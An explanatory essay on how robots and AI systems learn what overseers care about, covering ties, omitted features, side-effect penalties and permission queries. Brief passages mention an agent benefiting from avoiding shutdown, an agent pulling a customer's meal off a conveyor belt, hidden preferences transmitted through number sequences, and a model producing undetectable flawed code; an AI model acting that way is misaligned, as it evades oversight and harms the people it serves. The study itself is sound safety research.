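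A tie may also hold only in the situation that the overseer had in mind. Someone who doesn't mind coffee on the carpet the day before the cleaners come may mind a lot the day after. A weighted sum of features can't represent this, since it gives the carpet the same weight every day. The meaning of a tie also depends on how the question was worded. The human reviewers in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could call a tie if two responses were equally good "for the stated criterion", with correctness as the main consideration. Such a tie is weak evidence about whether readers would mind if one response were twice as long.

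### Indifference, indecision and imperceptible differences

An overseer may also decline to choose because they can't decide. Suppose the robot can carry the coffee either past a sleeping baby or over an heirloom tablecloth. The overseer cares about both risks and can't say which is worse, so they may still be unable to choose if the path past the baby becomes one minute shorter. But if the overseer doesn't mind which of two equally long ways around a table the robot takes, making the left-hand way a minute shorter would settle the choice.

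In the small-improvement test, an overseer who can't choose between A and B is asked to compare B with A+, an option they prefer to A. If they were indifferent between A and B, they would also prefer A+ to B, so if they still can't choose, they were not indifferent. *Indifference or Indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) showed more generally that choices can reveal the difference. If someone is indifferent between two options, any third option compares in the same way with both. If they are undecided, a third option may be clearly better than one of the two but not the other.

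Recording indecision as a tie can corrupt a reward model. If the overseer can't choose between A and B, or between A+ and B, a method that treats both answers as ties will move all three scores closer together. A and A+ differ only by a minute of the robot's time, so the method undervalues that minute. The robot will value speed less the more often the overseer finds the baby and the tablecloth hard to compare.

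Differences that are too small to perceive cause a similar problem. In a 1956 example, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce imagined a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The person is given about 400 cups that range between the two, each with slightly more sugar than the last. They can't taste the difference between any cup and its neighbour, so every neighbouring pair ties. A method that treated each tie as exact equality would conclude that one cube and five cubes are equally good. Rao and Kupper's threshold avoids this conclusion because it allows each cup to be slightly worse than the one before.

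The small-improvement test can mistake an imperceptible difference for indecision if the improvement is too small. Suppose the overseer notices only gaps of more than 1 point, and A is 0.8 points worse than B. Improving A by 1.2 points, a change the overseer would notice on its own, puts A only 0.4 points ahead of B, so the overseer calls a tie again. If the improvement is more than twice the threshold, an overseer who was indifferent or could not perceive the difference will always choose. An undecided overseer may still not choose after a much larger improvement. The robot can also tell the overseer what it has measured, such as that one path takes 4 seconds longer. This lets the overseer judge a difference they could not perceive, but it is less likely to help an undecided overseer, who usually knows the facts already.

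A simpler precaution is to offer separate answers for ties and for being unable to judge. The reviewers in *Learning When to Trust* had a fourth button, "Both bad / cannot judge", although it combines cases where both answers are bad with cases where the reviewer cannot compare them. The simulated overseers that *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts from an earlier benchmark can skip a question or declare the options equal. Separate buttons help only if people know which one applies. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers reflect no underlying preference and that developers lack the tools to identify them.

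Asking people the same question again can show that their answers are unstable, but not why. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days, on a scale that included "about the same". They favoured the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Answers of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out when they tested models. A person might change such an answer because they are indifferent, undecided or have only a weak preference, so a robot would still need the small-improvement test to tell these apart.

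### A proposal to train for equal probabilities

An informal, untested proposal from 2025 goes beyond giving tied answers equal scores. It would "calibrate indifference" by training a language model to produce each of two tied answers equally often. It also suggests tasks in which outputs can only be judged right or wrong as a set, such as naming a random whole number from 0 to 99. Training would reward the model for spreading its answers evenly over many attempts.

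The worry behind the proposal is that training can reward quirks that raters don't notice. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a language model that prefers owls can pass this preference on to a copy of the same original model when the copy is trained on number sequences the first model generated, even though the sequences never mention owls. The argument is that if a hidden preference affects even random-looking numbers, training the model to produce truly random ones might remove the preference.

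Indifference does not imply equal probabilities, however. If two answers are equally good, any mixture of them is equally good, including always giving the first. Tie-aware DPO allows for this by leaving a three-to-one ratio of probabilities unchanged, while the proposal would force it to one to one. Forcing equality could be awkward for text, where a long answer normally has a far lower probability than a short one simply because it contains more words. It would also fail on Luce's coffee, because each cup would become as likely as its neighbour, and the model would serve five cubes as often as one to someone who clearly prefers one.

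The most serious risk comes from important differences that people can't see. Suppose a model writes safe code 99 times in 100 and code with a hidden security flaw once, and reviewers can't tell the two versions apart. Training the model to produce both versions with equal probability would raise the share of flawed code from 1 per cent to 50 per cent.

The random-number tasks avoid this danger, since an even spread is the right answer there. But a model could learn to pick numbers evenly as a separate skill and keep its preference for owls. Researchers could check this by giving a model a known preference, training it on these tasks and then looking for the preference in unrelated conversations. Until someone does, the tasks seem more useful for looking for hidden preferences than for removing them, though an uneven spread might only reflect a harmless habit, such as choosing 42 too often.

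## What people mention and what they leave out

A tie can show that two options are about equally good, but not why. An overseer who says "I chose this path because it was quicker" names time as a feature that matters and doesn't mention the carpet. Several training methods treat such an omission as a sign that the overseer doesn't care about the missing feature.

### Swapping the features nobody mentioned

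*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that relies on what people leave out. The overseer compares two options and describes, in ordinary language, which features mattered to the choice. The program treats all other features as irrelevant. It then makes new training examples by swapping the values of the irrelevant features between the two options and keeping the overseer's answer.

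In the paper's example, each option has two features. The overseer prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) and says that the first feature mattered most, perhaps because it measures how poisonous a mushroom is. The program swaps the second feature's values between the options and infers that the overseer would also prefer (0, 2) to (10, 1). One unmentioned feature gives one new pair, and five give up to 31.

To see how this changes the learned weights, call them w1 and w2 and subtract the rejected option's score from the preferred one's:

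Original pair: −10 × w1 − w2

Swapped pair: −10 × w1 + w2

A negative w2 would help explain the original answer but make the swapped one harder to explain by the same amount. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the fit improves less and less as the lead grows, so the gain on one pair never makes up for the loss on the other. Whatever the value of w1, the two pairs together fit best when w2 is zero.

Peng and colleagues considered two versions of the method. In the first, the program can only exchange the values that the unmentioned features have in the pair, which assumes that these features are irrelevant in this context, for these values. In the second, it can give the unmentioned features any values, which assumes that they are irrelevant in general. The researchers chose the first because it is more cautious.

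The general version can be a much stronger claim than the cautious one. Someone who doesn't mention a drop of coffee on the carpet might still object to a whole pot. If the second feature runs from 0 to 100, the general version also implies that the overseer would prefer (0, 0) to (10, 100) and (0, 100) to (10, 0). For both to be true, 100 units of the second feature must matter less than 10 units of poison. The cautious version is a hundred times weaker, since it requires only that one unit matter less than 10 units of poison.

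The cautious version gives only partial protection, however. Peng and colleagues' reward function adds up a separate score for each feature, so it cannot represent a feature that matters in some comparisons but not in others. Swapping values within a single pair still pulls the feature's weight towards zero for every comparison.

### Decisive features and relevant features

An overseer may also leave out a feature because another one settled the choice. Suppose a forager loses 1 point for each unit of poison and gains 2 points for each unit of flavour. The original mushrooms score 2 and −6, and the swapped ones score 4 and −8. The forager prefers the less poisonous mushroom in both pairs, so the program's new example is correct, and the forager did choose because of the poison.

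The conclusion is still wrong, because the two pairs together bring the weight on flavour to zero. A robot with that weight predicts a tie between (0, 1) and (0, 2), while the forager would choose the tastier mushroom about 88 per cent of the time. This error is called a false indifference, which means concluding that an overseer does not care about a feature when they do. The forager noticed everything and described the choice honestly. Asking more questions about equally safe mushrooms could correct the error.

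*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents two versions of a method that differ on this point. Overseers give a reason in free text, such as "because it avoids collisions", so nobody has to list the features in advance. A language model converts the reason into a direction in the space of numbers that the reward model uses to represent behaviour. The program can then split each option's score into a part along that direction and a remainder.

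The strict version requires the two remainders to be equal and penalises the square of any difference. The looser version requires only that the stated reason favour the chosen option by more than the remainder does. In the original mushroom pair, the chosen mushroom is 10 points ahead on poison and 2 points behind on flavour. The strict version penalises the 2-point difference, which pushes flavour out of the score. The looser version is already almost perfectly satisfied, so it leaves flavour alone. Hwang and colleagues recommend the strict version when a few recurring reasons explain most choices, and the looser one when many reasons are plausible.

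The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot whose training data always paired the right size of object with the same colour, which made colour a spurious feature. Using people's stated reasons, the method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the other methods after the colours switched. One of those other methods adapted pragmatic feature preferences but used only the features people named. It had no list of features, so it could not swap the unnamed ones, and the result is weak evidence of how well swapping would have worked.

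### Did the studies test people's own indifference?

Peng and colleagues combined swapping with questions that ask the overseer to also compare the two options feature by feature ("Do you prefer the colour of A or B?"). They first tested the combination with a simulated overseer that compared mushrooms. Each mushroom had six features, such as colour, smell and weight, and the overseer cared about one, three or all six. The combined method learned accurate reward functions from fewer comparisons than the standard method, and each part helped on its own. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, which is also when a complete explanation leaves the most features to swap.

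The second study used descriptions people had written for an earlier flight-booking dataset. Each flight had eight features, including price, airline and number of stops. One description read "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 turned each description into a list of relevant features. Across 20 reward functions, the method again learned faster than it did from comparisons alone.

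The third study recruited 36 people online and divided them equally among three kinds of question. Each person answered 30 questions about mushrooms. Explanations again led to better reward functions, especially when few features mattered. People who gave explanations were no more frustrated than people who only chose a mushroom, and they did not take significantly longer. People who compared every feature without explaining which ones mattered were more frustrated and took longer.

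All of these people were describing reward functions assigned to them, not their own tastes. The researchers gave the 36 participants a reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score from it. For the people who wrote about flights, a program had drawn the reward functions at random. If smell had a weight of zero on a participant's sheet, leaving it out was an accurate report of the sheet. The study shows that people can pass on such information with little effort, but it could not test whether people who leave out smell are indifferent to it. A real forager might leave it out because both mushrooms smelled the same, because poison alone decided the choice, or because they never noticed the smell.

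Swapping also requires features that a program can exchange. This is easy for the weight of an imaginary mushroom but, as Peng and colleagues point out, hard for text. Swapping the toxicity of two answers means rewriting them, which data augmentation for language reward models tries to do.

### Turning an instruction into a mask

*Masked IRL* looks for omissions in instructions rather than in explanations. Its robot arm carries a mug across a table, and 19 numbers describe the scene at each moment. Twelve give the position and orientation of the robot's hand, three give the person's position, three the laptop's, and one the height of the table. Each demonstration comes with an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o reads the instruction along with a description of the scene and marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). The list of marks is called a mask.

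The reward function is a neural network, so there is no single weight that a program could set to zero. The method instead adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to each irrelevant number in turn, and penalises the network if its score changes:

masking loss = average over demonstrations of Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) × |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

Here s runs over the moments in a demonstration, r is the score given the instruction, and m_j is the mark for number j. Relevant numbers have a mark of 1, so they drop out of the sum. Training minimises

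total loss = demonstration loss + λ × masking loss

where the demonstration loss measures how badly the reward function explains what the person did. The factor λ was 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

If the score were a simple weighted sum, changing number j by a random amount that averages one half would change the score by half of its weight, so the penalty at each moment would be λ × |w_j| / 2. A number marked irrelevant would therefore carry a fixed penalty per unit of weight. The network will still put weight on that number if doing so helps explain the demonstrations enough to outweigh the penalty.

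The obvious alternative is to replace the irrelevant numbers with zeros before the network receives them. Those numbers can then never affect the score, even if the demonstrations strongly suggest that they should.

### Soft penalties and hard deletion

When the masks came from the simulated overseers' true preferences, the penalty and deletion both did better than a standard method that reads the instruction but has no mask. With GPT-4o's imperfect masks, the penalty still did better than the standard method, but deletion did poorly, and its disadvantage became clearer with more demonstrations. The standard method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the penalty, and deletion needed up to 33 per cent more.

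Deletion probably fails because it throws away numbers that matter, as Hwang's team explains. The formula may explain why extra demonstrations help the penalty. As written in the paper, it sums the demonstration loss but averages the masking loss. Each new demonstration therefore adds evidence against a wrong mark, which deletion cannot use, while the penalty stays the same size.

The team also tried the method on a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts covering 50 sets of preferences. They measured regret, the difference in true reward between the best available path and the path that scored highest under the learned reward function. Regret was 44.8 per cent lower than for the standard method with GPT-4o's masks, and 59.4 per cent lower with perfect masks.

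*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) had earlier reported a similar problem with deletion. Its networks picked up spurious correlations when they received both positions and orientations, so the team added an automatic test that kept whichever set of numbers seemed to generalise better. The test chose correctly in about 85 per cent of experiments, but learning got worse when it chose wrongly. The team suggested that the robot could ask the person instead.

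A soft penalty has the same effect as deleting a feature when the demonstrations contain no evidence about that feature. For example, the vase stayed intact on every path, so giving it weight would incur the penalty without explaining the demonstrations any better, and it gets no weight. Under a soft penalty, a feature that the overseer left out of the instruction can still get weight, but only if their behaviour shows that they care about it.

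*Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker and colleagues, presents a method for finding features that a person's demonstrations covered poorly. A language model first judges whether each feature is relevant, yes or no, and the robot drops the irrelevant ones before deciding what to ask about. If the language model wrongly rejects a feature, the robot will never ask about it.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replaced this filter with a graded one. The more likely a feature is to be irrelevant, according to the language model, the harder the robot's initial guess of zero is to change, but an overseer's answers can still overturn a wrong judgement. In simulation, the full method scored 13 per cent higher than standard questioning after five questions. Treating only the irrelevant features this way brought a smaller improvement.

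However, part of the design removes this protection. The robot can ask the overseer to concentrate on the features it is unsure about. It then assumes the overseer ignored everything else, so the answers cannot change its beliefs about features it considers irrelevant. If the language model has classed the vase as irrelevant, the robot will keep treating it that way however many questions the overseer answers.

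*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) also involves deleting features. Its system, FLEX, changes the robot's list of features whenever a person corrects the robot. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds the laptop to the list, then widens the entry to all electronic devices. It also checks each feature and removes any that seem irrelevant, such as the distance to a bowl. Widening helps cover things the person didn't mention, because someone worried about a laptop probably also cares about a phone. Removal is riskier, since people who correct one mistake rarely list everything the robot was doing right.

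The paper also gives some idea of how much an unnecessary feature harms the robot's behaviour. A competing method that only adds features scored 0.95, where 1 is the best possible behaviour, in scenarios whose only problem was an irrelevant feature. The robot can learn from demonstrations to give such a feature a small weight, so removing it brings little benefit. The same method scored only 0.59 when the robot needed to add one feature and remove another, so leaving irrelevant features in can sometimes do harm.

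### How often a mask drops something that matters

*Masked IRL* also measured the quality of the masks when instructions were vague. Some instructions left out the object ("Stay away") and others left out what to do about it ("Table"). GPT-5 tried to clarify them by comparing the person's demonstration with the shortest path. For example, if the arm had curved around the laptop, "Stay away" became "Stay away from the laptop". Its suggestions included the correct reading 76.4 per cent of the time.

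The paper reports precision and recall. Recall is the share of relevant numbers that the mask keeps, so 1 minus recall is the rate of false indifference. 1 minus precision is the share of kept numbers that were irrelevant.

| Instruction | Relevant numbers that the mask dropped | Kept numbers that were irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 9.0% | 46.9% |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 11.8% | 29.5% |
| Clear from the start | 0% | 21.1% |

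Clarification raised the paper's combined measure of accuracy from 0.67 to 0.78, but all of the improvement is in the last column, because the robot had fewer irrelevant numbers to distract it. It was no less likely to lose a relevant one, and may have been slightly more likely, although the difference of 2.8 percentage points is within the margin of error. This may be because the language model keeps almost everything when an instruction is vague, whereas a wrong clarification gives it a reason to drop something relevant. If "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the table" when the person meant the laptop, the mask will probably drop the laptop.

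The 0 per cent for clear instructions is encouraging, but a program wrote those instructions from the simulated overseer's true preferences, so they matched what the overseer cared about. The result shows that the language model keeps what an instruction mentions, but not how often real people fail to mention something they care about. The percentages also count lost numbers rather than accidents, and losing a single coordinate of the laptop's position might be enough to cause a spill.

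### Asking people directly

A system can ask people which features are irrelevant instead of inferring this from what they leave out. Peng and colleagues chose not to ask in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, because the question seemed redundant and the list of irrelevant features could be very long. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues had tried asking in an earlier paper, *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023). It began with a pilot study in which five people watched a simulated robot fail and then selected the features that were relevant to its task. None did better than chance.

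Two of the five selected too many features because they were unsure which ones would affect the robot. The other three left out features that mattered. For example, when the task was to "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", they selected the target's colour but not its shape. The target in front of them was a pan, and they hadn't considered that it might be something else in another scene. They left out the shape because they took it for granted, not because they were indifferent to it.

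The researchers then tried asking people about one feature at a time, with an example. After the robot fails, the person demonstrates the task correctly. A program searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot behave as the person did. If the robot crashed while fetching a glass mug but would have succeeded with a ceramic one, the person sees both versions and says whether the material should matter. If the person says it should not, the program copies the demonstration, changes the material in each copy, and trains the robot on all of them.

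Twenty people gave 240 responses across three simulated environments. They identified the cause of the failure much more accurately when they also saw the successful version. They also judged whether the feature mattered for the goal the researchers had assigned. When it did matter, they recognised this 79 per cent of the time and missed it in the remaining cases, even though the question named the feature and showed them an example. Direct questions are therefore much better than asking for a complete list, but a single answer is still weak evidence when a mistake would be serious.

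### When silence is evidence

People who use AI systems leave a great deal that they care about out of their instructions. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) examined records of people working with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software. In 56 per cent of the sampled sessions, an important requirement, such as the scope of the task or how to check the result, appeared only after the first instruction. Users may have thought of some of these requirements only after work began, but an agent that treated the first instruction as a complete list would have been wrong either way.

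People leave other requirements unmentioned because they expect anyone to understand them. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 AI models on 205 requests that looked simple but had unstated constraints, including protecting privacy, ensuring accessibility and avoiding catastrophic mistakes. The models could discover these constraints by exploring a simulated environment, but the best model succeeded in 48.3 per cent of the scenarios.

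How much an omission reveals depends on how likely the person would have been to mention the feature if they cared about it. Let p be the probability that they care, before they say anything, and let q be the probability that they would mention the feature if they did. Assume that people never mention features they don't care about. Bayes' rule then gives

P(cares, given silence) = p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p)

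Some invented numbers show how much the result can vary:

| Situation | Cares, before (p) | Would mention it (q) | Cares, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forager gives every reason for a choice and omits colour | 50% | 90% | 9% |
| Forager gives only the main reason and omits colour | 50% | 30% | 41% |
| Overseer asks for coffee and doesn't mention the vase | 95% | 5% | 95% |

Swapping every unmentioned feature amounts to assuming that q is 100 per cent, so that not mentioning a feature would prove that a person doesn't care about it. That was reasonable for participants who were reading weights from a sheet. But silence about the vase is almost no evidence of indifference, because hardly anyone who asks a robot for coffee adds that it should not break things on the way.

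A designer can make omissions more informative by raising q. Asking overseers for every reason instead of the main one should help. Showing them pairs that differ in only one feature, which also make ties informative, should help too, because an overseer who cares about that feature has an obvious reason to mention it.

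## Asking which side effects are allowed

If an overseer asks a robot for coffee without mentioning a vase it could break, the robot learns almost nothing about whether the overseer cares about the vase. The robot's designer could penalise every change beyond what the task requires. This would protect the vase but also block changes that nobody would mind. The designer could instead have the robot ask the overseer which changes are acceptable.

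### Penalties on all change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise a robot for losing options. Their measure compares the world after the robot's action with the world as it would have been if the robot had done nothing. For each possible situation s, it records how much harder s has become to reach, and then takes the average:

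penalty = average over s of max(R(after doing nothing, s) − R(after acting, s), 0)

R measures how easily the robot can reach s, from 0 (impossible) to 1. The robot maximises its task reward minus β times the penalty, where β is a number the designer chooses. Breaking a vase is penalised because the robot can no longer reach any situation where the vase is intact. Making an omelette breaks eggs just as permanently, so the method relies on the reward for the omelette outweighing the penalty.

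Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, measures options by goals instead of situations. The designer gives the robot a set of extra goals, and the penalty is the total change in how well the robot could achieve them:

penalty = Σ_i |Q_i(acting) − Q_i(doing nothing)|

Q_i is the best score the agent could still get on goal i. The goals can be random. In tests on small grids, five were enough to make an agent avoid side effects. The formula also penalises gains in ability, because otherwise an agent could benefit from avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can hinder desirable changes.

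Neither penalty depends on what the overseer cares about. Suppose a robot could make two permanent changes, soiling the carpet and breaking the vase. Ignoring the robot's own position, there are four possible situations, all reachable at the start. Soiling the carpet makes the two clean-carpet situations unreachable, so the relative reachability penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. Breaking the vase also makes two situations unreachable, so its penalty is 0.5 too. Doing both leaves only one situation reachable, for a penalty of 0.75. If each change saves three minutes and each minute is worth one point, the robot makes both changes when β is below 8 and neither when β is above 8, so no value of β makes it soil the carpet but leave the vase intact.

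Knowing that the overseer is indifferent to the carpet solves this problem. The designer can treat situations that differ only in the carpet as the same, leaving one with the vase intact and one with it broken. Soiling the carpet now carries no penalty and breaking the vase still carries a penalty of 0.5, so any β above 6 gives the right behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a related change, giving some situations more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback.

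Choosing the overall strength of a penalty is difficult too. In most of Turner and colleagues' experiments, the agent gets 1 point for reaching its goal, which ends the episode. It can then achieve none of its extra goals, so it receives the full penalty, which the researchers scale to λ. Its total is 1 − λ, so it never finishes the task if λ is above 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts this weight while the agent is in use and gives guarantees about the long-run rate of bad outcomes. But adjusting the weight alone cannot distinguish the carpet from the vase, because the weight multiplies both penalties equally.

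### Free, locked and unknown features

Zhang, Durfee and Singh had the robot ask about particular changes in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018). In their example, a robot must turn off a switch on the far side of a building as quickly as it safely can. The building has a carpet, three boxes and three doors. The robot has four main routes, from fastest to slowest:

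| Route | What the robot would change |
|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet |
| Through the room, moving box 1 | Box 1, door 2 |
| Through the room, moving box 2 | Box 2, door 2 |
| Through the room, around all the boxes | Door 2 |

The robot knows how its actions would affect each feature, but not which of these effects the overseer minds. It sorts the features into three groups. Free features are those it knows it may change, such as its own position and the switch. Locked features are those it knows it must not change. Unknown features, which here include the carpet, the boxes and the doors, are each either free or locked in the overseer's view, but the robot has not been told which.

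Until it learns otherwise, the robot treats unknown features as locked. It finds the best plan under this rule with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a sum subject to constraints. The quantities to choose are x(s, a), the expected number of times the robot takes action a in situation s, with later times counting for less if the designer discounts the future. The program maximises

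Σ x(s, a) × r(s, a)

where r is the task reward, under two constraints. One is that the robot must leave each situation as often as it enters it, apart from the start and any discounting, so that the numbers describe a possible journey. The other is

x(s, a) = 0 whenever a locked or unknown feature in s differs from its starting value

The second constraint is stricter than a penalty because no amount of saved time can justify breaking it. In the example, it rules out all four routes, so the robot has to ask before it can reach the switch.

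### Which features are worth asking about

Asking about all seven unknown features would be tedious, and some of the answers would make no difference. To find the features worth asking about, the robot first plans as though every unknown feature were free. The best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is worth asking about. With the carpet locked, the best route moves box 1 and opens door 2. With box 1 locked as well, the best route moves box 2. With both boxes locked, the best route goes around them and adds no new features to ask about.

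Box 3 and door 3 never appear, because no combination of answers would make the best plan change them. Door 1 is already open. That leaves four relevant features, which the overseer could lock in 16 combinations. The plans the robot has already found settle 11 of these, so it solves only five planning problems, instead of the 128 it would solve if it tried every combination of the seven features.

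Zhang and colleagues prove that this search finds every plan that could turn out to be the best safe one. Whether a feature is relevant depends on the building and the task, so the search doesn't involve guessing what people care about, unlike the language-model filter in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. Any feature the robot never asks about stays locked.

### The minimax-regret question

Suppose the overseer says the robot may open door 2. The robot now has a safe route, but it is the slowest one. If the robot may interrupt the overseer only once more, to ask about at most k features, it needs to choose those features well.

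Zhang and colleagues choose the question with the smallest maximum regret. The regret of a question is how much better the robot could have done by asking a different one, and the maximum is over everything the overseer might turn out to allow:

maximum regret of q = max over q′ and c of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

Here q′ is another question of the same size, c is the set of changes the overseer would allow, and u is the value of the best safe plan after the answer. With invented times of 6, 8, 9 and 14 minutes for the four routes, and one feature per question, the calculation is:

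| Question | Worst case | Time after this question | Time after the best alternative | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet? | Carpet locked, box 1 free | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Box 1? | Box 1 locked, carpet free | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Box 2? | Box 2 locked, carpet free | 14 | 6 | 8 |

The robot should ask about the carpet. If it could ask about two features, it should ask about the carpet and box 1, because the worst case would then be that only box 2 was free, with a regret of 5 minutes.

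This rule can lead the robot to ask a less useful question because it ignores how likely each answer is. If there were a 1% chance that the overseer allowed a dirty carpet and a 50% chance that they allowed the robot to move box 1, asking about the carpet would save an average of 0.08 minutes and asking about box 1 would save 3, but the robot would still ask about the carpet.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated 6-by-6 grid, where a robot had to get from one corner to a switch in the opposite corner. They placed 10 carpets at random in each of 1,500 trials. The robot received no penalty for walking on a carpet but usually received one for walking on bare floor, so permission to cross carpets could be useful. The left column and top row never had carpets, which guaranteed one safe path. The robot could ask one question about k carpets before it moved.

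Their algorithm always found a question with the smallest maximum regret. An exhaustive search did too, but took much longer as k grew. A greedy method, which builds up a question by adding features that reduce regret, did about as well for small questions but worse for larger ones. The advantage was greatest when all 10 carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four. When it could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions did well.

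The researchers also scored the questions by average regret, giving every carpet the same chance of being free. Their method beat the greedy one except when that chance was close to 0 or 1. Because the chance was the same for every carpet, this test could not show how much is lost by asking for a permission that is unlikely to be granted.

Permissions can also come with conditions. In another test, the overseer might allow the robot to open a door only if it closed the door again before finishing. The greedy method used its two questions on the same door, asking whether it was locked and whether the robot would have to close it. The minimax method asked about the door and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one extra step.

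For large buildings, Zhang and colleagues suggest approximate ways to choose questions. These may waste the overseer's time, but they don't make the robot less safe, because its final plan still changes only features known to be free.

### When no safe plan is known

The minimax method assumes that the robot already has a safe plan and is looking for a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that has no safe plan yet. The robot asks the overseer about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the overseer. It starts with an estimate of how likely each feature is to be free, and tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

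In a small example, the upper route to a switch changes features 1 and 2, and the lower route changes features 1 and 3. Feature 1 has a 50% chance of being free, and features 2 and 3 each have a 60% chance. An obvious heuristic is to pick the route most likely to be allowed and ask first about the feature on it that is most likely to be free, which means starting with feature 2 or 3.

It is better to start with feature 1, because both routes need it. Half the time feature 1 is locked, and the robot can stop after one question. Otherwise it asks about feature 2, and asks about feature 3 only if feature 2 is locked:

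0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7 questions

If the robot starts with feature 2 and finds it free, it still has to ask about feature 1, for a total of two questions. If feature 2 is locked, it asks about feature 3, and then about feature 1 if feature 3 is free:

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) = 2.24 questions

The robot doesn't know whether a safe plan exists, so it can't focus only on finding one. Zhang and colleagues therefore score each feature by how much an answer about it is likely to help both in finding a safe plan and in showing that none exists. Feature 1 scores 0.75, and the others each score 0.5.

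This score can lead to unnecessary questions when permission is unlikely. If feature 1 is free with a 90% chance and the others with a 10% chance, the score still favours feature 1, and the robot asks 2.71 questions on average. Starting with feature 2 and then asking about feature 3 usually shows that both routes are closed, and takes 2.09 questions on average. A second score, which estimates how many questions remain, favours feature 2 here. In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, both scores came close to the smallest possible number of questions. Finding the true optimum with 14 carpets took about 41 seconds per question.

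### Limits of a list of permissions

Both papers assume that the robot has a complete list of features and that the overseer understands them. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house. The rule about unknown features protects only features that the designer thought to include, so it would not have prevented this if the list contained only boxes, doors and carpets. Saisubramanian and colleagues also write that finding representations people can understand when a robot questions them is largely an open problem.

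The papers also assume that the overseer's answers are correct, but people in the *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* study sometimes missed a feature that mattered even when a question named it. Wrongly allowing a side effect is usually worse than wrongly forbidding one.

Another assumption is that the answer about one feature reveals nothing about any other. When an overseer refuses to let the robot soil one carpet, the robot learns nothing about the next, so it may ask more questions than necessary. Combining permissions can be more dangerous. The overseer might not mind an open inside door or an open outside door, but strongly object to both being open because the cat could escape. A robot that asked about each door separately would believe it could leave both open at once.

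Finally, the 2020 paper assumes that features stay the same unless the robot changes them. The constraint compares each feature with its starting value, so without this assumption, a box moved by a person would count as a violation. Comparing with the starting situation can even lead an agent to interfere with people. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Agents that were penalized for losing options relative to the starting situation took the dish off the belt, because an eaten meal cannot be restored.

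A set of free features is a kind of whitelist, a list of permitted changes with everything else ruled out. Other whitelists can be more precise by permitting a change in only one direction. For example, a whitelist might let the robot repair a broken vase but not break an intact one, whereas if the vase's condition is a free feature, the robot may do either.

Designers can also penalize unlisted changes instead of forbidding them. The robot could then make a trivial unlisted change for a large benefit, while Zhang and colleagues' robot would give up its task to avoid it. This helps when some harm is unavoidable, as when every road to a car's destination has puddles that could splash pedestrians. But the designer again has to choose the size of the penalty, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it even when the overseer would have refused to allow the change.

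### Other forms of feedback

In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a robot learns about side effects by choosing among several forms of feedback. It can ask the overseer to approve or reject an action, correct it, say which of two actions is safer, or demonstrate a safe one. It can also infer which outcomes are acceptable from where the overseer looks. The robot groups similar situations, asks more about the groups where its predictions were most wrong, and chooses a form of feedback based on how informative it has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the overseer is to respond.

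In four simulated tasks, this approach reduced harm about as well as the alternatives or better. Using corrections alone worked after relatively few answers, but it requires someone to watch the robot constantly. The feedback in the navigation, vase and box-pushing tasks came from a program, and the method assumes that all answers are accurate.

Several of these formats can lead the robot to treat actions the overseer doesn't care about as forbidden. If the robot asks which of two actions is safer and both are safe, the overseer picks one at random and the robot labels the other unacceptable. When the overseer corrects the robot, it labels every action except the overseer's as unacceptable in that situation. Letting the overseer answer that two actions are equally safe would avoid the first mistake, and asking separately about the alternatives would avoid the second.

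The robot also assumes that every action is harmless until feedback suggests otherwise, which is the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' default. If it runs out of questions before it learns about vases, it may break one that Zhang's robot would walk around.

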